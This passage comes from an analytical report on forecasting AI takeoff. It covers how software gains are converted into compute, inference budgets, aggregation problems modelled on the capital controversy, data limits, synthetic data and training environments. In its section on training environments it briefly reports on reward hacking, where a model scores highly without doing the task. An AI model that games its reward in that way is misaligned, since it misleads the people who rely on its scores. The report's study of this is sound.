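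The conversion rate also depends on how much post-training a model has already had. *Thomson* (2026) describes a run-time method that uses about four times the compute per query. The method added 6.1 points to an open model's average score, but only 2.0 points after the model's developers had post-trained it further. A gain measured on the first version would overstate the method's effect on the second.

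### Capability at a given budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much the limit on inference compute affects test scores by giving models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added 12 points. But on HealthBench, a medical test, a budget about 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

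These scores count a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half the runs the testers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15 points with this feedback and 8 without it. The 8-point gain may be a better guide to research questions with no known answer.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate, was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. By Ord's exchange rate, this twentyfold increase in tokens is equivalent to about seven times the training compute. But if a 1 per cent rise in training compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45 per cent, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated for software tasks, the sevenfold longer horizon is equivalent to about 75 times the training compute.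 The estimates cover different tasks, so neither is clearly wrong, but the choice between them changes a forecast of effective compute by a factor of about ten.

Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. Among models released over about a year, AISI's trend in time horizons was around 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Whitfill and colleagues used METR's time horizon to estimate the growth of S, and their method gives threefold growth a year for a seven-month doubling time. If a larger token budget also made METR's trend 60 per cent steeper, that estimate would rise to about fifteenfold, even though the models would be the same.

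### Gains without a finite value

The definition assumes that enough extra training would eventually match the improvement. To see what happens if it would not, suppose the plain model's error rate falls with compute towards a floor, q<sub>∞</sub>:

q(C) = q<sub>∞</sub> + a·C<sup>−α</sup>

An improvement that lowers the error rate from q to q* then has a gain of

((q − q<sub>∞</sub>) / (q* − q<sub>∞</sub>))<sup>1/α</sup>

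If a plain model has an error rate of 40 per cent, a floor q<sub>∞</sub> of 10 per cent and an α of 0.3, lowering the error rate to 20 per cent is a gain of about 39, and lowering it to 11 per cent is a gain of about 84,000. The gain grows without limit as the error rate approaches 10 per cent, and below 10 per cent no amount of compute satisfies the definition. Near the floor, misestimating q<sub>∞</sub> even slightly can therefore change the gain by orders of magnitude.

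An agent program that lets a language model run code, store memories and browse the web can complete tasks that no bare language model could attempt. Davidson and colleagues consider the compute-equivalent gain meaningless in such cases and left many scaffolding techniques without an estimate. They suggest comparing one agent with another instead, which gives a finite number but leaves out the improvement from a bare model to the first agent.

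A finite gain can also correspond to a model that nobody could build. Epoch points out that there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and that synthetic text would probably change how performance scales. The formula can give a useful technique a gain below one if larger models do worse on a test. In Davidson and colleagues' repeat estimate, chain of thought raised the larger model's accuracy on a set of algebra problems by more than ten percentage points, but its gain was only 0.05 because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without it.

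Forecasters usually drop such cases, since one infinite value would make any average infinite. The remaining average covers only tasks that plain models could already do to some extent, so it leaves out improvements that enabled new kinds of work, which may include much of what an automated researcher does.

### When a rough average is good enough

Davidson and colleagues defend the measure as informative in aggregate, though they have little confidence in any single estimate. Forecasts of dates can still be useful despite fairly large errors in these estimates. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, overstating a one-time gain by a factor of two moves a predicted date by less than four months, and overstating it tenfold moves the date by a year.

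There is also some evidence that an average gain across tasks is meaningful. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, o1 scores 12.5 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated, that difference corresponds to about a sevenfold increase in effective compute, close to the tenfold gain Epoch found by a different method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best performance developers achieve after post-training rises quite consistently with training compute, and more consistently than the scores of models straight from pretraining. Post-training may therefore act as a multiplier on compute across a broad range of models, even if its size depends on the task.

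The average is less useful when a forecast depends on one kind of work. Epoch expects reasoning training to help most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. AI research involves a lot of coding, but also choices that take months to prove right or wrong. An average can also rank systems wrongly for a given job. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

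A larger error can arise when the improvement depends on longer thinking. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that a company can run fewer copies of a model at once if each copy needs more inference compute. Suppose a technique has a gain of 10 but uses 30 times as many tokens per task. The same chips can work on only a thirtieth as many tasks. A takeoff model that raises the number of copies in proportion to S would instead multiply that number by ten, overstating it 300-fold. The extra cost may be temporary, since Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase would disappear in about one and a half to two years, which is still a long time in a forecast where software efficiency doubles every few months.

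Forecasters can also mistake a one-time gain for a growth rate. If reasoning training provides a single tenfold gain, it multiplies S by 10 over the next five years, whereas a new technique of the same value every year would multiply S by 100,000.

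## Combining many software improvements into one number

Multiplying each new gain into S treats all software improvements as amounts of the same thing, though they are very different. Some change the architecture, which is the layout of the neural network. Others change the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the network's parameters during training, or the selection of text the network learns from. Still others rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chips.

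Some improvements don't fit the definition of S. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Since physical compute (C) counts operations, a faster kernel leaves S unchanged and raises the C that a company gets from its chips. This is still software progress, because the hardware is the same, so a takeoff model has to count it exactly once. Other methods mainly make training more stable. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a single efficiency figure captures only part of algorithmic progress.

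Economists spent two decades arguing about how to combine different kinds of capital into one number. They worked out the conditions under which a single number can stand for many different things, and those conditions also apply to software.

### The units of capital

To calculate technology as a residual, Solow needed a figure for the capital stock, K. In 1953 the economist Joan Robinson complained that teachers write K in an equation and then hurry the student along, hoping "he will forget to ask in what units K is measured". Labour can be measured in hours, but looms and blast furnaces have no common physical unit.

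The total value of a set of machines, found by adding up their prices, depends on the interest rate, because machines take time to build and to earn back their cost. But the simple theory of the time used the quantity of capital to explain the interest rate. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) recounts how Robinson's colleague Piero Sraffa asked what use such a quantity was if economists needed the interest rate to calculate it. Robert Solow and Paul Samuelson, at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, defended the simple theory, and the dispute between the two Cambridges lasted from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s.

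It turned on an effect called *reswitching*. In an example from Samuelson, there are two ways to make champagne from free grapes. The brandy method uses 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. The wine method uses 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. Wages paid early cost more because they accumulate interest, so at an interest rate *r* the costs are

brandy: 7(1 + r)<sup>2</sup>

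wine: 2(1 + r)<sup>3</sup> + 6(1 + r)

| Interest rate per period | Cost of brandy method | Cost of wine method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 | Brandy |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 | Wine |
| 150% | 43.8 | 46.3 | Brandy |

Producers switch from brandy to wine when the interest rate rises above 50 per cent, and back to brandy above 100 per cent. In this example, a fall in the rate to just below 100 per cent goes with less capital per worker, contrary to the simple theory, in which a lower rate always goes with more. In 1966 Samuelson conceded that the theory's predictions "cannot be universally valid".

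In 1965, Franklin Fisher worked out when different kinds of capital can be combined into a single quantity, K. According to Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, his theorem allows the machines of firms that make the same product to be added into one stock only if the firms all have the same production function, apart from a factor for how efficient their machines are. If one firm's machine is as productive as three of another's, for example, that ratio must stay the same however much labour works with them. Real firms rarely meet this condition. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, warned applied economists of "insurmountable aggregation problems".

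### The separability condition

Fisher's theorem is a case of a more general rule, which economists associate with Wassily Leontief. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be the levels of two kinds of software improvement, such as optimizers and data selection, and let z be anything outside this group that also affects performance, P. We can replace x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> with a single number S, so that

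P(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, z) = F(S(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>), z)

if and only if the ratio

(∂P/∂x<sub>1</sub>) / (∂P/∂x<sub>2</sub>)

does not depend on z. The ratio is the rate at which one improvement can make up for less of the other. If a 1 per cent better optimizer is worth as much as 2 per cent better data selection, it must be worth that much in small and large training runs, and in every architecture outside the group.

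Optimizers seem to fail this test when architecture is outside the group. Adam saves compute in Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. A forecaster can deal with this by including architecture in the group, so that S describes whole designs. The most important variable outside the group is then the scale of compute.

Separability would give a forecaster a ranking of software that holds at every scale. The equation E = C × S also requires each level of S to save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Otherwise, the size of a software gain will depend on the training run.

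Some groups of improvements come close to meeting both conditions. One example is the set of changes between an early Transformer and a modern one, since the two designs have nearly the same exponent. Kernels also combine easily. If they affect training only through how many operations the chips perform per second, that one number summarises all of them. Baqaee and Farhi describe a similar case in economics, an "island" of producers that supplies the rest of the economy with one product. Outsiders need to know only how much the island delivers.

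Improvements that steepen the curve of performance against compute fail. Suppose that the steeper curve crosses the old one at C<sub>0</sub> operations. For power-law curves, the steeper design is then worth the same as a constant saving by a factor of

(C/C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

where *k* depends only on the two exponents. Let C<sub>0</sub> be 10<sup>13</sup>, and suppose the steeper design is worth a twofold saving at 10<sup>16</sup> operations. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations it is worth an eightfold saving. The rate of exchange between steepening the curve and a constant saving therefore depends on C, which is outside the group, so no single S covers both.

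The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the Transformer would cross at roughly 10<sup>13</sup> operations, below which the LSTM would be the better design. But the researchers fitted the curves only to runs of at least 10<sup>16</sup> operations, so the crossing is an extrapolation and may not exist.

### Software rankings that switch back

The formulas of Gundlach and colleagues also imply a software version of reswitching. It involves DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which corrected an older rule for balancing model size and training data. The older rule was nearly right for medium-sized runs but poor for much smaller or larger ones, so the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.6 at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, by almost nothing at 5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and by a factor of 3.4 at 10<sup>22</sup>.

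Suppose laboratory A follows the old rule but has an improvement, perhaps a mixture-of-experts design, that halves the compute it needs at every scale. Laboratory B lacks this improvement but uses the corrected balance. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations B has the better software, because the corrected balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.6, while A's improvement reduces it by a factor of 2. A is ahead at 5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and B is ahead again at 10<sup>22</sup>. Which laboratory has more S therefore depends on the scale, just as which way of making champagne uses more capital depends on the interest rate.

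The analogy with capital is weaker in other respects. Sraffa objected that the theory was circular because it used the interest rate to measure K and used K to explain the interest rate. Compute has a physical unit and can be counted without knowing S. A forecaster can specify that S applies to runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and rank any two designs by the loss they reach at that scale. An economist who fixed the interest rate in the same way would be assuming what the theory was supposed to explain.

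Reswitching is therefore a smaller problem for models of a software-only explosion than for models in which compute grows a thousandfold. It can still occur when hardware is fixed, because the size of a training run, the number of experiments and the supply of data are all outside the group and can change during a takeoff.

### The order in which improvements arrive

Statisticians often have to track a group of things that grow at different rates without knowing whether a true aggregate exists. They can use a *Divisia index*, named after the French economist François Divisia, which adds up small changes:

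growth of index = w<sub>1</sub> × growth of x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × growth of x<sub>2</sub> + …

Each weight, *w*, reflects how much the item currently matters, and the statistician updates it as conditions change. Economists usually base the weights on shares of spending.

Cunningham and colleagues use a formula of this form to measure the growth of research effort (R), weighting the growth of human staff, experiment compute and inference compute by each one's share of research spending. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share, as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 per cent.

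When an input grows quickly, its weight strongly affects the index. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. A rise that large in one input adds about 5 per cent to the index if the input's weight stays at 1 per cent, and 58 per cent if it stays at 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the weight of inference compute.

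The value of a Divisia index can also depend on the order of events. Suppose an index of software alone starts at 1, and two inventions follow. One cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at any scale. The other is the steeper design described above, which cuts it by a factor of 2 at 10<sup>16</sup> operations and 8 at 10<sup>22</sup>. If the steeper design arrives while training runs are still small, the index doubles. It then triples when the other invention arrives, after training runs have grown, and ends at 6. If the steeper design instead arrives second, after training runs have grown, the index first triples and then rises by a factor of 8, ending at 24.

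Both histories end with the same software and the same compute, so the models perform equally well. In the history where the index ends at 6, the steeper design became four times as valuable after it was introduced, but that gain was counted as compute growth. If each history took six years, a forecaster would measure software growth of 35 per cent a year in that history and 70 per cent in the other. The order of the improvements would make no difference if each one saved the same proportion of compute at all scales and in all combinations.

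Robinson thought history was a deeper problem than reswitching. In 1953 she wrote that "the very process of moving has an effect upon the destination", so that an economy's final position depends on how it gets there. Software development may work this way too. Engineers who work on Transformers find further improvements that suit Transformers, so a different history may change the final software as well as the index.

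### When one part holds back the rest

An aggregate can also fail at a single scale of compute, if AI improves some parts of the software much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two parts whose compute costs add, because training cannot do without either. If S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the parts, then

1/S = 1/S<sub>1</sub> + 1/S<sub>2</sub>

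Suppose that each part uses half the compute at first and that only the second part improves:

| Gain in part 2 | Gain in the whole | Part 2's share of compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold | 9% |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 1% |
| 1,000-fold | 2.00-fold | 0.1% |

If parts 1 and 2 each use half the compute, making part 2 ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 per cent of the original. Improving part 2 alone can't reduce the total by more than half, because part 1 still uses as much compute as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

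If the parts multiplied instead, so that S = S<sub>1</sub> × S<sub>2</sub>, a tenfold gain in either would increase the whole tenfold. Better data and better kernels should combine roughly this way, since fewer training tokens and faster operations each shorten the same run. Forecasters who multiply separately measured gains assume that all gains combine this way, although the ablation experiments on Transformer components showed that gains can overlap.

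The additive form changes the condition for an explosion. Suppose AI helps to improve only part 2, while part 1 stays fixed. Let *w* be part 2's share of compute. A 1 per cent gain in part 2 raises S by *w* per cent, and *w* shrinks as part 2 improves. Putting this into the growth equation for software gives acceleration in S only while

λε*w* − β − (1 − *w*) > 0

With one part, *w* is 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier one, λε > β. With two parts, feedback is weaker because S responds less to gains in part 2, and the last term accounts for the shrinking share. With λε = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the values for which software accelerated in the earlier example of ten doublings, acceleration now requires *w* above 94 per cent. If the two parts start out equal, the growth of S slows from the start.

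Even a very small neglected part eventually slows growth. If part 2 begins with 98 per cent of the compute, the growth rate of S rises by about 5 per cent while S roughly triples. By then part 2's share has fallen to 94 per cent, and growth begins to slow. S can never rise more than fiftyfold, because part 1 still needs its 2 per cent of the original compute. In a model with a single S and the same exponents, growth would speed up without end.

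Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and consider spurts likely because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. They expect it to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less where checking takes many, as in designing architectures. Most of the past efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from replacing the LSTM architecture with the Transformer. If architecture remains that important, AI may at first speed up the work that contributes less. Some of the easily checked parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a kernel that already reaches 50 per cent of the possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

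If people keep improving part 1 at their usual pace after a spurt, the growth of S slows towards that pace rather than stopping. A company would also notice which part was using most of its compute and move researchers to it. The explosion could resume if AI systems learned to help with part 1. The two-part model therefore does not rule out an explosion, but it makes the outcome depend on the part that AI helps with least, and a single S cannot represent this dependence.

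### The case for an approximate number

The Cambridge critics won the theoretical argument, yet most economists still use a single number, K, for all capital. Baqaee and Farhi attribute this partly to the lack of a practical replacement, since nobody had the data and computing power for a model with thousands of capital goods. Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, mocked the critics' reasoning by comparing it to giving up cars for aeroplanes because a car turns out to need five tyres instead of four.

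Solow's more modest defence was to treat the data "as if" a simple model had generated them, to learn the rough size of its main parameters. He distinguished a "highbrow" approach to capital, which is exact and keeps the many kinds of capital separate, from a "lowbrow" one, which is approximate and adds them up. He preferred the lowbrow approach for practical questions but thought it had to draw on the highbrow one. A takeoff modeller can defend S in the same way, because a forecast needs only a stable relation between research effort, S and performance over the range it covers, not a true aggregate at every scale and for every mix of improvements.

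Such a relation always exists over a short enough range. Baqaee and Farhi note that weighting an aggregate by current shares is correct for small changes but produces errors when changes are large enough to alter the shares. In the two-part example, a forecaster who kept part 2's weight at one half would predict that a 10 per cent gain in it raises S by 4.9 per cent, close to the true 4.8 per cent. For a tenfold gain, the forecaster would predict a 3.2-fold rise, but the true rise is 1.8-fold. The approximation is good enough for predicting next year's models from this year's, but much riskier for the ten or more doublings in a typical simulation of an explosion.

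A good fit to past data doesn't prove that the relation will last. Cohen and Harcourt cite a simulation by Fisher in which an aggregate production function fitted the data well as long as the shares of income going to labour and capital stayed constant, even though no true aggregate existed. Software efficiency may have grown smoothly for a similar reason, if human researchers spread their effort over architectures, data and kernels in fairly steady proportions. If AI systems that are far better at kernels than at architectures replaced those researchers, the proportions would shift just when the forecast starts to depend on them staying steady.

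### How a failure would show in data

Laboratories could detect most of these failures with measurements they already know how to make. If a single S multiplies compute, a new design should save the same proportion of compute over an old one in small and large runs. If that proportion grows with scale, S is not a fixed multiplier. If one design is more efficient in small runs and the other in large runs, no single S can even rank them correctly at every scale.

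Path dependence would cause two ways of measuring the same progress to give different results. A laboratory can multiply the gains it recorded when it adopted each improvement, or it can retrain the oldest design at today's scale and compare it directly with the newest. In the example of the two inventions, the recorded gains multiply to 6 in one history, while the direct comparison gives 24 in both. Retraining an old design at full scale is expensive, so a laboratory would probably have to compare the two designs at several smaller scales and extrapolate.

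To predict a growth spurt, a laboratory would need to record the progress of each part of its software separately, along with that part's share of compute. Cunningham and colleagues recommend documenting which types of algorithm gain most from AI-assisted research. If one part improved rapidly and its share of compute fell, but the total compute needed to reach a fixed loss barely changed, another part would have become the bottleneck. A forecaster who tracked only the total would notice this late. For example, when part 2 starts with 98 per cent of the compute, the growth of S accelerates through its first doubling and shows no sign of the fiftyfold limit.

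## Accounting for data, training environments and feedback

More compute helps only if an AI model has enough data to learn from. For years developers trained larger models on more text, so the measured benefit of extra compute included the benefit of extra text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent each year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A takeoff model that uses a single number for effective compute cannot represent this difference in growth rates.

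### Model size and data as separate terms

The standard scaling law for language models has separate terms for the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

The first term is the floor, L<sub>∞</sub>. The second is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected DeepMind's original estimates after finding that these fitted the data poorly.

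Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best choice is about 20 tokens per parameter. If compute grows fourfold a year, keeping to that ratio requires about twice as much text each year.

Suppose instead that a developer has 15 trillion tokens and can't get more. The developer can still use extra compute to train a larger model:

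| Parameters | Operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.921 |
| 1 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.881 |
| 10 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.863 |
| 100 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.855 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.849 |

If the dataset stays the same size, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before, and no amount of compute lowers it below 1.849. A model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.845. Its training would take 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the same as the 100-trillion-parameter model in the table.

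A forecaster who wants to express extra text as compute can ask how much compute the developer would need to match its benefit using only the original 15 trillion tokens. For the model with 10 trillion parameters, the answers are as follows, as multiples of the original 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

| Amount of text | Compute used with the extra text | Compute needed without it |
|---|---|---|
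| 2 times | 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 times | 3 | 39 |
| 4 times | 4 | 320 |
| 5 times | 5 | about 21,000 |
| 5.4 times or more | 5.4 or more | No amount is enough |

The compute-equivalent of extra data therefore grows without limit, and it also depends on model size. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, using ten times as much text lowers the loss about as much as using ten times as many parameters, because limited size and limited data contribute almost equally to the loss.

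The numbers are uncertain because DeepMind's models had at most about 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. With DeepMind's original constants, the point where extra compute could no longer make up for missing text falls from 5.4 times the data to 2.4. The formula may also need to change. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a law in which size and data interact usually predicts losses better than one with separate terms. In one set of runs, it cut the error in predicting larger models' losses by about two-thirds. The exact effect of missing text is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, but a limit of this kind exists whenever part of the loss depends only on data.

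### Repeated and synthetic text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the simplest formula, in which each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one. If that fraction is one half, all passes together are worth only twice the first, even with unlimited repetition. Real models can do worse, because after too many passes they *overfit*, meaning they learn accidental details of the training text and predict new text less well. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the standard law cannot represent overfitting and does not distinguish between tokens seen and unique tokens.

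Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much repeated text is worth by training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They replaced D in the scaling law with

D + η·D′

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of one such token relative to a new one. The value falls as a developer adds more of them, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower for larger models. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 new tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition is worth about four extra copies of the text. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, it is worth about 0.6 of a copy.

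Developers can also have an AI model rewrite their text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. The rewritten versions helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had almost stopped growing by the 32nd version. Inserting generated explanations into the original documents worked better, matching 1.80 times as much real text. A much larger model from outside the experiment wrote the new text, so some of the gain may be knowledge that it passed on. The researchers argue that this does not explain all of the gain, but a laboratory training the most capable model so far has no stronger model to learn from.

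The form of the synthetic text also affects how much models learn from it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens and found that models consistently learned more from tables, maths problems, lists of questions and answers, and tutorials than from carefully selected web text. Producing synthetic text takes a moderate share of the compute. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), it took 27 per cent of the total for a 400-million-parameter model and 19 per cent for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

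Developers can turn compute into data by generating synthetic text, but it is unclear how well this works for the largest models. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that training on paraphrased text becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters. They generated their paraphrases with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, so paraphrases from a stronger model might work better.

Better training methods can also lower the minimum loss achievable with a fixed amount of text. In their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues compared methods by training models on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual method, the loss began to rise once they used too many parameters or passes over the data. Making the penalty on large parameter values about 30 times stronger than usual prevented this, and the loss approached 3.43 as models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained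 models lowered the limit to 3.27. Averaging the predictions of larger models worked best. Even with unlimited compute, the usual method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that result, so the new method has a finite data-equivalent gain but an infinite compute-equivalent gain.

### Training environments

Reinforcement learning requires tasks for an AI system to practise, rather than text for it to predict. A *training environment* consists of a task, a setting in which the system can act, and a program that scores the result. For a programming task, the setting might be a copy of a code repository, and the score might depend on whether the finished code passes tests.

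Developers first built training environments for mathematics and coding, where a program can easily check answers. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies and found rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports and using spreadsheets or the sales software Salesforce. The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. Preventing it takes many rounds of testing and repair, which makes it hard to produce more environments without lowering their quality.

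Some training environments are copies of commercial websites. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that suppliers hire developers overseas to rebuild sites such as DoorDash for about $20,000 each. It also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. More than 35 companies sell training environments of some kind.

Nobody publishes a count of the environments that leading laboratories own, and spending figures are scarce. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but this figure covers much more than environments. Hundreds of website copies would cost a few million dollars, perhaps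 $20 million at most, so they would be only a small part of a billion-dollar budget.

The compute for training on a task is a separate cost. An estimate discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts it at $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. One reader objected that laboratories probably make around 10,000 attempts, which would raise the cost to $1,000 to $10,000. If a laboratory spent that same amount on building each task, it could build 100,000 to a million tasks for a billion dollars, not counting the training compute.

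That number would still be a poor guide to the resulting model, because tasks differ so much in value. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* describes a choice between a few carefully built tasks and many generated ones, which tend to be less varied and to give weaker signals. Mechanize predicts that laboratories will pay for quality, though it has a commercial interest in that prediction. A task's value also depends on the model, so an environment that was useful for last year's model may be worthless for this year's. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns almost nothing from a task it always solves or always fails.

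The value of a training environment depends above all on the skill it teaches. A copy of a food-delivery site may help a model use websites without making it any better at designing experiments. If a forecaster uses a web-browsing test to convert that gain into effective compute, then enters the result in the growth equation for software, the takeoff model will predict faster AI research even if the trained model has only improved at using websites. Conversely, an environment based on AI research tasks could speed up research while barely changing the score on a general index.

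### Feedback that takes calendar time

A test suite can score a program within minutes. Other feedback takes much longer, and more chips do not make it arrive sooner. Examples include whether a business plan made money, whether users still like a product after six months, and whether a new material survived a winter outdoors.

The reader who questioned the cost estimate on Redwood Research's blog guessed that a laboratory would want about 100 successive rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model makes many attempts at once and then learns from the scores. The 100 rounds would take about four days if each attempt takes an hour, but more than eight years if each takes a month. Extra compute allows more attempts per round, but each round still has to end before the next can start.

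A laboratory can try to avoid the wait by building a simulator. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* proposes using real-world data to build simulations in which robots practise before returning to the real world. Practice in a simulator can run faster than real time, but the robot also learns the simulator's errors. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his fellow researcher Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so AI systems have to keep learning from experience.

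Slow feedback matters less if skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. Models already complete tasks that take people a day or more, although much of their training uses shorter tasks. But people learn some things about long projects only by working on them, such as which early shortcuts cause trouble a year later.

The growth equation for software has no term for time spent waiting for feedback. The exponent λ reflects duplicated work among parallel researchers, but the pace of progress can still rise without limit as research effort grows. A faster takeoff leaves time for fewer rounds of feedback per doubling of software efficiency. If each round takes a month, developers can complete six when a doubling takes six months, but only one when it takes a month.

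Slow feedback may hold back AI research less than other work, since researchers can measure a small model's loss within hours. Skills in business, medicine or engineering could therefore lag while software research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, a shortage of data for broad capabilities can stop them from accelerating without affecting the loop in which narrow capabilities and algorithms improve each other.

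### How takeoff models treat data

The AI Futures Model, a takeoff model from December 2025, has no separate variable for data. It implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, set his own median forecast at mid-2032, later than the late-2030 date the model gave with his settings. His main reasons were unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. He guesses that modelling data would push the forecast "a bit" later, at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

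The assumption has a large effect once AI speeds up research. Suppose software efficiency triples each year, with half of that growth rate coming from better data and half from better algorithms. If AI makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast, efficiency grows about 59,000-fold a year if data keeps pace, but about 420-fold if data improves only at its old rate. The exponential growth rate in the second case is little more than half as high. The slowdown would be greater if algorithms could not make up for missing data.

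Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to capability with its own feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, some of that output pays for more data, and the data makes AI more capable. Data can therefore strengthen an acceleration as well as hold it back. But they have no estimate of how strongly capability responds to data, and they leave this loop out when they put numbers into their model, partly because economic feedback is slower. They also take their figure for how strongly capability responds to compute from past models, most of which used more data as well as more compute. If the supply of data stops growing, that figure will probably be too high.

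Software progress might make up for a shortage of data by reducing how much data models need. Ho and colleagues estimated separate rates for data and parameters. Their central estimates imply that better software cut the data needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and the parameters needed by a factor of only 1.06. Cunningham and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect that data will not become a bottleneck. The support is weak, because neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. The evidence from past models shows that the two rates together were positive, but not how much each contributed.

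How software gains are divided between parameters and data matters a great deal for a forecast. The model with 10 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.863. If better software makes its parameters 100 times as effective, the loss falls to 1.852, and further gains of the same kind can never bring it below 1.849. If better software instead makes its data 100 times as effective, the loss falls to 1.838. Effective compute depends on the product of effective parameters and effective data, so it rises 100-fold in both cases and can't be used to rank the two models, even though the second performs better.

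Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot show whether developers needed less data because their algorithms used it better or because the data was better. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Some of that progress may be hard to repeat, since a developer can remove the worst web pages only once. Cunningham and colleagues consider data for post-training more promising, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments and AI systems could help design them.

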